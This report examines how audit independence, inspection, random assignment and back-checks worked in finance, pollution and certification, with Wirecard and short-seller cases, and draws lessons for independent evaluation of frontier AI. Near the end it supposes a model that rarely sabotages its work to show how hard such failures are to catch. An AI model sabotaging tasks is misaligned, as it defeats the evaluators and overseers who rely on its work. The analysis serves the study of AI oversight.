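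Researchers can hardly test the effect of the bans on contingent fees and share ownership, because the bans cover every auditor, leaving no comparison group. The bans remove a direct reward for a favourable conclusion and impose little burden, which is a good enough reason to keep them. But somebody has to check compliance. In January 2000 the SEC published a review of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) that had found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, mostly involving investments, with nearly half the firm's partners admitting at least one.

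The 15% limit would not have affected Andersen's work for Enron and rarely constrains large firms, but it matters more for small ones. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that supplied a larger share of a small American audit firm's fees had more suspicious accruals, but the link disappeared afterwards. This supports the worry about dependence, though it does not show that 15% is the right threshold. An evaluator paid equally by each client would need at least seven clients to stay under the limit, which would be difficult if it worked only for frontier AI developers.

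### Inspecting the auditors

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB now inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, read the auditor's working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If it didn't, they record a Part I.A deficiency. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

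*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, and others, including China's at the time, did not. Auditors who could be inspected issued more going-concern warnings, reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups looked similar before inspections began, so lasting differences between countries are an unlikely explanation.

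In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticized an audit firm's checks of its clients' financial controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions on controls to clients whose accounts contained errors. This is better evidence of improvement than a general rise in adverse opinions, because auditors could have raised false alarms to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for some of the improvement.

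The PCAOB can also require changes without publishing its criticisms. According to its 2026 report on KPMG, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but clients and investors don't learn what the problems were.

Inspections work less well if firms know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and used stolen lists of planned inspections to revise its working papers in advance. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

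### The 2025 results and the PCAOB's future

*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest deficiency rates, from inspections of 780 audits by 143 firms. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
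| Other US firms outside global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside global networks | 76% | 58% |

One commentator finds the largest firms' improvement suspiciously fast. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%, and that the Big Four's earlier trend implied a combined rate of 14% to 17% for 2025. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and firms can privately ask the board to remove findings from a draft report. The commentator suspects that some firms did this and succeeded, but admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

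Some evidence also counts against that suspicion. In September 2025, months before the new board took over, the PCAOB's acting chair had already described lower deficiency rates (Bloomberg Tax, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). The large falls at smaller American firms are hard to explain as a favour to the Big Four. Inspectors also still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026), so they had not become lenient everywhere.

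Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) shows that the Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, before rising to 26% in 2022. Auditing probably didn't get twice as bad in two years and then three times better by 2025. Some of the movement may come from which audits inspectors chose and how strictly they judged them. The PCAOB's chair says the board is still trying to identify what caused the latest results.

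The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's association, argues that the deficiencies matter less than they appear to. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That is reassuring about the accounts, but companies correct only the errors that someone finds, and a deficient audit might have missed some.

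The PCAOB itself depends on Congress and the SEC. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% lower than the year before, and cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The SEC's chair described the cuts as a check on the board's power over audit firms. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board has approved a further reduction, which still needs the SEC's approval. Before these cuts, the budget had risen by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, according to a former board member quoted by the law firm King & Spalding.

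The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. He wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) says this could let inspectors examine more audits. It would also give firms some influence over where inspectors look. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Enforcement had already slowed. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit cases completed in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

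### Which rules worked

Ideally, researchers would count the frauds auditors missed before and after each rule, but they see only the frauds that come to light. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and 30 become public. If a reform halves the number of frauds to 50 but doubles the share that becomes public to 60%, the public still sees 30, and the reform appears to have had no effect. Some frauds also stay hidden for years. EY gave clean audit reports to Wirecard, a German payments company, long before it collapsed in 2020.

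Sarbanes-Oxley introduced the consulting bans, stricter partner rotation, stronger audit committees, PCAOB inspection and harsher criminal penalties for executives at about the same time. Andersen's collapse also alarmed every other audit firm that year. A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 therefore can't separate one rule's effect from another's. Lamoreaux's study is valuable because PCAOB inspection reached some countries and not others, which made it possible to compare the two groups.

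The evidence is strongest for inspection, followed by independent audit committees. Firm rotation probably weakens the incentive to please a client near the end of an auditor's term, but the loss of knowledge may cancel the benefit. The one-year wait and the 15% limit mainly improve appearances at large firms, since neither would have changed much at Enron. The consulting ban clearly makes auditors look more independent, and it prevents the worst cases of auditors checking their own work, but nobody has shown how much it improved the average audit.

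### What AI auditing lacks

AI laws have begun to copy some of these rules, but accounting has institutions that make them easier to apply. Its auditing standards are detailed enough for an inspector to tell an audit firm that it lacked the evidence for its opinion. AI evaluators have no such shared standard, so an inspector who disagreed with an evaluator might have only their own judgment to rely on.

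Accounting is also a large profession, so a big firm can replace a partner after five years with someone equally qualified. The largest companies, however, have few firms to choose from. There are so few AI evaluators that requiring them to rotate, or to wait before taking a job, could leave nobody qualified to do the work.

Auditors also face serious consequences for bad work. Investors can sue them, and Andersen lost its business after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. People harmed by an AI system have no equally established legal claim against an evaluator that missed the danger.

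PCAOB inspectors can demand an auditor's working papers and read confidential evidence. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector. An inspector with the same powers could have checked METR's November conclusions about Anthropic against the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report.

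## What happens when the inspected firm no longer picks and pays its inspector?

Company auditors in the United States answer to an outside inspector, but the companies they audit still choose and pay them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that needed pollution audits no longer chose or paid their auditors. Auditors then became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. Studies of car emissions tests, factory labour audits and website seals also find signs of leniency where inspectors depend on business from those they inspect, but these studies are less conclusive because nobody assigned inspectors or payers at random.

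### Pollution audits under the old system

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Under the system described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

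The system had some of the same safeguards as company auditing. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

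### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
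| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight in practice | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

For these repeat readings, called back-checks, college staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which plants the colleges would visit. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they had no future business to protect.

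In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. In the earlier inequality for hiding a flaw, random assignment removed most of the renewal value and back-checks raised the chance of exposure.

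### How often auditors had been lying

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre, but the colleges found that only 41% did.

Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, whereas the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention, because if plants had really been polluting just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring, so very clean plants got no credit for being clean.

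Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings met the limits. Auditors' readings of the same pollutants at the same plants were 29 percentage points more likely to meet them.

### What the new system achieved

Under the new system, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

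The same audit firms reported differently under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. Comparing these firms' readings directly with the back-checks gave a result in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

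These auditors were often making up numbers, and they stopped when lying became riskier and less profitable. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the unintentional bias that Moore and colleagues describe, in which auditors believe their own lenient judgments. Back-checks could reveal that bias too, but a sincere auditor might not know how to correct it.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' research network, reports the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the decrease in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference.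 Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator was also most likely to act against these plants. When its own inspections found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 1.5 times over the limit. More truthful audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

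### Which change mattered most?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but there is only indirect evidence of each change's effect.

**Pay for accuracy** has the best evidence of a separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the new pay scheme began, with no similar jump under the old system. Duflo and colleagues reasonably attribute the jump to the pay scheme, though something else could have changed at the same time.

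Paying auditors for accuracy can't explain all of the increase in reported pollution, because auditors under the new system were already reporting more in the first year, before that pay began. Their readings then fell from season to season until the pay scheme started. Plants may have been getting cleaner, as Duflo and colleagues believe, but auditors may also have noticed that nobody was punishing inaccuracy.

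The evidence for back-checks is weaker. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, apparently because they realised these plants could be back-checked too.

The higher fee probably did little by itself to make auditors more honest, since audit firms that earned more under the new system did not become equally honest at the other plants they audited. But auditors did need enough money to take the readings.

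There is no separate evidence on the effect of random assignment. The argument for it is that the other changes would be easy to undermine without it. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning work, and an occasional back-check might not outweigh that. Without back-checks, a randomly assigned auditor could still collect the fixed fee without measuring anything, or take a bribe. A government that copies only one part of the package should therefore expect a smaller improvement.

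Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they call these figures far from definitive. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would willingly pay into one. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors.

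Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL does not report whether audits have remained accurate since then.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also call for random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines and put a separate agency in charge of monitoring auditors. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which may let some companies keep choosing their auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and limited transparency could weaken auditors' credibility.

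### Emissions tests when drivers can choose

New York State fixes the price of a car emissions test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations between 2007 and 2010 and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Losing a customer could be expensive, because stations often earn far more from servicing and repairs than from the test.

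Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each added competitor a station passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect of each competitor is small, but the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

Bennett and colleagues did not retest the cars, so they inferred cheating from the pattern of results. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among stations open to the public, the effect appeared mainly for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Together, these findings make an innocent explanation, such as better-maintained cars in busy areas, much less likely.

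In 2010 the state also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences. Even with a fixed price and regular checks, stations had a reason to be lenient as long as customers could go to another station. This gives some support for including random assignment in the Gujarat package, although the New York study did not test random assignment.

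### Factory audits paid for by the factory

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. The brand, the supplier or the supplier's agent may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

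The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the result. But there were no back-checks to show whether the higher count was more accurate. Brands usually decided who would pay, and they might have paid for the audits they particularly wanted to be strict. Short and colleagues' interviews suggested that a supplier's record did not drive the decision, which makes this less of a worry.

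Other features of the audit mattered about as much as who paid. Teams found 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Mixed-gender teams found 7% more than all-male teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses found, on average, about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A brand that sent poorly trained auditors could easily lose the benefit of paying for the audits itself.

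### Seals, scores and certificates

Selling certificates can also affect who applies for them. A dubious website has more to gain from a privacy seal than one that customers already trust. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers earned money for each seal they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant. In *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011), he found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other websites.

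Edelman's earlier summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, puts the share of untrustworthy sites at 5.4% among certified sites and 2.5% among the rest. It used ratings of more than 500,000 popular sites from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that checked websites for problems. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe judged privacy practices, so a site could meet its standards and still fail SiteAdvisor's. But a customer who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled.

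Edelman could be right even if the certifier rejects 12% of applicants. Suppose 10% of applicants are untrustworthy and the certifier rejects half of those, along with a few honest sites with poor paperwork. More than 5% of the approved sites will be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites that never applied. Readers of a voluntary AI safety certificate would likewise need to know which developers sought one and why.

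A high score can also result from a weak standard. In July 2011, an auditor from a firm that Jensen Farms had hired gave the Colorado melon grower 96% for food safety, despite noting that it washed its melons without a disinfectant. Weeks later, the farm's cantaloupes caused a listeria outbreak that killed at least 33 people. The farm's payment may have encouraged leniency, but an auditor paid by someone else could have given the same score if the scoring rules allowed it.

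A current dispute concerns Delve, a startup that helps companies show they meet standards for protecting data. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims, including that Delve fabricated evidence and steered customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. If the claims are true, the companies that relied on the certificates may face legal trouble.

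Delve disputes the accusations. It says the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, which also reports that several clients have said they are moving to competitors. Templates could explain similar wording, but not evidence of security measures that never existed. The allegations remain unproven, and because the accuser is anonymous, it is hard to know what they stood to gain. Back-checks of a random sample of Delve's customers could help settle the question by testing whether the security measures described in their reports were in place.

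### Why AI is harder to back-check

The Gujarat researchers could send someone else to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be checked in nearly the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model answered 80% of a fixed set of questions correctly, another evaluator can run the same questions on the same version. Repeating the test may be easier than measuring smoke again, because a saved model does not change from week to week.

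Both evaluators need to test the same version of a model with the same settings. Epoch AI's retest of o3 was in effect a back-check, but it could not show whether OpenAI's first score was false, because it used a different version of the model and a changed set of problems. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day, which is one reason to make back-checks unannounced. An AI back-check would likewise need to cover the version that people actually use, without giving the developer time to prepare a special one.

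Rare failures are harder to back-check. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 tasks, and two honest evaluators each watch it perform 10,000. Each has about a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage, so nearly half the time one will report a problem and the other won't. Paying evaluators based on how well they agree would punish many of them for bad luck. It could also discourage a red team from looking for unusual weaknesses that a second team would probably miss.

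Many of the most important questions about AI have no agreed limit either. A back-check can show that a model completed a dangerous task in 12 of 100 attempts, but not whether 12 is too many. When METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether a risk report supported its conclusion, a third reviewer could have given another opinion, but no instrument could have shown who was right. Paying evaluators to match that third opinion would reward them for guessing what the reviewer thought.

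Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more volunteered than the new system needed. There are far fewer AI evaluators, and they specialise in different risks, so a random draw could assign a team to work it doesn't know how to do. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may work better where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. Evaluators who spend months learning how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models are in the same position, and a year-long assignment might end just as they become useful.

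## Are short sellers who publish accusations accurate?

Activist short sellers make money when the company they accuse loses value, which gives them the opposite incentive to an auditor paid by its client. Studies of well-known activists suggest that many of their specific accusations point to real problems. Pseudonymous attacks are less reliable, since share prices tend to fall after them and then recover. Some short sellers were rightly suspicious of the payments company Wirecard years before its auditor and regulator were. In 2026, a US jury convicted Andrew Left, a prominent activist, of fraud, mainly for misleading the public about his own trades.

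### How a short seller earns

Short sellers borrow shares they think are overpriced, sell them and buy them back later. Suppose a short seller borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $50,000. If the price falls to $45, the short seller buys them back for $45,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $5,000, minus a borrowing fee. If the price rises to $80 instead, the short seller loses $30,000. The possible loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can go.

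Most short sellers keep quiet and wait, but activists research a company, short its shares, publish what they found and often start buying the shares back within hours or days. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) explains why small investors in particular publish. Borrowing shares can be difficult and expensive, and the price may rise further before the truth comes out. By publishing, they persuade the company's shareholders to sell, which brings the price down sooner.

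An activist who leaves early is paid for persuading people, whether or not the accusation is true. In this invented example, the activist has again sold 1,000 borrowed shares at $50:

| | Price after two days | Price after a year | Profit if closed after two days | Profit if closed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is a fraud | $45 | $5 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| The activist exaggerated | $45 | $50 | $5,000 | Nothing |

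An activist short seller who always closes the position two days after publishing has a reason to exaggerate, because an accurate report probably takes months of work and an exaggerated one much less. Closing early is not a sign of lying, though, because a fraudulent company's share price can keep rising for years, and an activist who waits may run out of money before it falls.

Reputation gives activist short sellers a reason to be accurate, because investors react more strongly to someone who has been right before. Suppose a trusted activist earns $500,000 from a report and a distrusted one earns $100,000. An activist who plans 20 more reports would lose $8 million if investors stopped trusting them, so a false report is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 6%. Someone who is about to retire, or who can start again under a new name, has much less to lose. *Responding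 to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) cites a theoretical model in which even an activist with a reputation to protect earns the most by mixing some false reports with true ones.

The law also discourages lying, though imperfectly. An activist who publishes false statements can face securities fraud charges, and the company can sue for defamation. But Brendel and Ryans note that companies sometimes sue over accurate reports too, hoping the activist will back down to avoid legal costs. Activists have won such cases by showing that their analysis was accurate or a matter of opinion. The law is therefore probably better at deterring invented facts than exaggerated opinions.

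### Evidence that short sellers find real problems

Short sellers as a group are good at spotting false accounts. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied American companies that regulators later pursued for misstating their finances. Short selling of these companies' shares rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe. The misconduct also came to light sooner where there was more short selling. But most of these short sellers never published anything, so the study is better evidence of their judgment than of the accuracy of public accusations.

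Ljungqvist and Qian studied 124 American campaigns by activist short sellers between 2006 and 2011, in which the target companies lost a total of $14.8 billion in market value. Investors looked up the targets' official filings much more often after a report appeared, so at least some of them seem to have been checking the claims. *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* found that target companies' shares fell about 7% relative to their expected performance. Campaigns with specific allegations accounted for the effect, while general claims of overpricing did little. Investors apparently pay more attention to evidence than to opinion, but a falling price shows only that they believed the report, not that it was accurate.

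Brendel and Ryans went further by following what happened to the companies. They collected 351 activist reports from 1996 to 2018 and classified the allegations by hand. Companies responded to only 31% of the reports. Some responded in more than one way:

| Company's response | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Public denial | 28% |
| Additional information for investors | 12% |
| Lawsuit or threat of one | 6% |
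| Internal investigation by outside lawyers | 4% |

Companies responded to about half of the reports that caused the largest price falls and about a quarter of the others. They were also more likely to respond when the short seller had new evidence. Companies that stayed silent had fewer bad outcomes later, apparently mostly because investors had not taken the accusations seriously. A company may ignore a weak accusation to avoid drawing attention to it, whereas in the persuasion game described earlier, silence counts against a company.

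The companies that launched internal investigations did worst. Stock exchanges were more likely to delist them, the SEC was more likely to take action over their accounting, and other companies were less likely to buy them. Directors have a legal duty to investigate credible signs of fraud, so they probably opened investigations where the accusations looked strongest. But only about 14 of the 351 reports led to an internal investigation, which is a small number to generalise from.

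Activists also seem to know when their evidence is good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* describes research on companies that activists accused of fraud. The more heavily investors had shorted a company just before the accusation, the more likely it was to correct its accounts, change auditors, face a class action or lose its stock market listing for poor performance. The corrections are the most convincing of these outcomes because the company itself admits that its accounts were wrong, whereas a false accusation could still cause a lawsuit or a delisting.

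Some accusations were right. The CUHK Business School in Hong Kong gives two famous examples. One is Gotham City Research's 2014 report on Let's Gowex, a Spanish provider of public Wi-Fi. Within a week of the report, Gowex's chief executive confessed to falsifying the company's accounts. The other is Muddy Waters' work on Sino-Forest, a company that claimed to be a leading operator of forest plantations in China.

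### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Short sellers are one of several groups that expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No group exposed more than a fifth of the cases that came to light without the company's managers or directors revealing them. Employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

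The share of frauds that short sellers expose is harder to measure, because they often act on a suspicion without announcing it. Dyck and colleagues inferred their involvement from unusually heavy short selling before the news broke. This method may credit short sellers with exposing a fraud that someone else exposed, or miss cases where only a few people were betting against the company.

The 10% figure for auditors is low, given that their job is to examine the accounts. It somewhat understates their contribution because it leaves out frauds they prevented and errors that clients corrected before publication. Still, it suggests that good access is not enough if the person who has it gains little from speaking up.

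The same study gives some evidence that money encourages people to report fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A whistleblower earns nothing from this scheme until the government has recovered money, whereas a short seller can profit from a claim that only alarms investors for two days.

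### Attacks under false names

Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, found much less reassuring results for authors who hide their identities. His paper *Short and Distort* (2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after these attacks and then rebounded sharply. Mitts estimated that the attacks had mispriced the shares by more than $20.1 billion in total, which is about $12 million per attack.

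If an accusation is true and important, the price should stay down on average once investors know about it, so the rebounds suggest that many attacks were false or exaggerated. Mitts also found unusual options trading around the attacks, which suggests that someone was profiting from the temporary falls. He compared writing styles and found signs that authors built up trust under one name, lost it and then reappeared under another.

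A rebound in the share price does not prove that a particular attack was false. Investors may have overreacted to a real but minor problem, or the company may have reassured them with a false denial. Some authors also have good reasons to hide their names. Employees, for example, could lose their jobs.

Readers can judge an accusation whose author stands to profit by checking the author's record and the published evidence. A named activist short seller with a long record loses future income by being wrong, and readers can look up how earlier accusations turned out. The author's identity matters less if the report includes contracts, photographs or company filings that others can examine. Readers have neither safeguard when an unknown author relies on unnamed sources. People who bet on security flaws in software also vary in how much proof they publish.

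### Wirecard

The authorities repeatedly focused on the financial motives of Wirecard's critics. In 2008 the head of a German shareholders' association accused the company of irregularities in its accounts. Wirecard hired EY for a special audit, and EY later became its regular auditor. German authorities prosecuted two men linked to the accusation for not disclosing that they were betting against the shares.

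The *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In February 2016 two short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, anonymously published a report under the name Zatarra Research that accused the company of involvement in money laundering. The share price fell sharply. BaFin, the German financial regulator, had the short sellers investigated for market manipulation. The shares recovered, and in September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

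In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that staff in Wirecard's Singapore office were suspected of forging contracts, and the shares fell again. On 18 February BaFin banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, saying it wanted to protect confidence in the market. It had never before banned short selling of a single company's shares. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers. EY signed Wirecard's 2018 accounts the same month.

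That October, the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's business with outside partners was fake. Wirecard hired KPMG to clear its name, but KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify most of the profits in question. In June, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. The two Philippine banks that were supposed to hold the money said that the documents describing the bank accounts were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

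Short sellers were right to distrust Wirecard and voiced their doubts years before its auditor did, but the collapse did not confirm everything they wrote. Zatarra's main accusation was money laundering, whereas the company failed because its cash was missing. Much of the best evidence came from Pav Gill, a former lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, and journalists who were not betting on the shares published it. KPMG's special audit then showed how little of its business Wirecard could document.

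BaFin had a legitimate reason to ask whether traders were manipulating the price, but it was wrong to act more forcefully against the accusers than against Wirecard. Many investors took the short-selling ban as a sign that the authorities trusted the company. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020, and BaFin's president lost his job the following January. BaFin employees had also been trading Wirecard shares. EY said that an elaborate fraud had deceived it. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

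### Andrew Left

Andrew Left published under the name Citron Research and often appeared on business television. According to *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, he made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by moving share prices with his commentary and quickly trading in the opposite direction. In June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of running a securities fraud scheme and of 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four other counts.

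One of the trades involved a recommendation to buy. In November 2018 Left bought options that would pay off if shares of the chip maker Nvidia rose within three days. He then announced that Citron was buying Nvidia and that the price, about $144 at the time, would reach $165 before it fell to $120. Less than two hours later, with the shares at about $150, he sold everything he had bought before the announcement and made at least $960,000. The forecast eventually proved correct, but Left's followers did not know that he had already sold.

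Prosecutors argued that Andrew Left's scheme worked only if small investors believed he was risking his own money on his advice, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. A financial stake can make an accuser seem more sincere, because most people don't bet heavily on claims they know to be false, but it is good evidence of sincerity only while the accuser keeps it.

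Prosecutors also said that Left had hidden financial ties to hedge funds while presenting himself as independent. The Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left* sets out the original charges, including an allegation that he used fake invoices and a third party to conceal payments involving one fund. Even readers who allowed for Left's short position in a company could not have allowed for any hidden ties.

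The verdict does not show that Left's criticisms of companies were false. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* says the core of the fraud was hiding what he planned to do with his own shares. Left testified that he had believed everything he wrote, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. The jury could have believed him and still found that he misled people about his trades.

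Left's published disclaimer said he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he should have said he would trade, since he already planned to. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that the judge's instructions allowed jurors to treat the omission as a half-truth. Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, thinks the judge wrongly applied a rule meant for companies that sell shares to the public, and that this gives Left good grounds for appeal. Left has said he will appeal. The judge set sentencing for 31 August 2026, and the most serious count carries a maximum of 25 years in prison.

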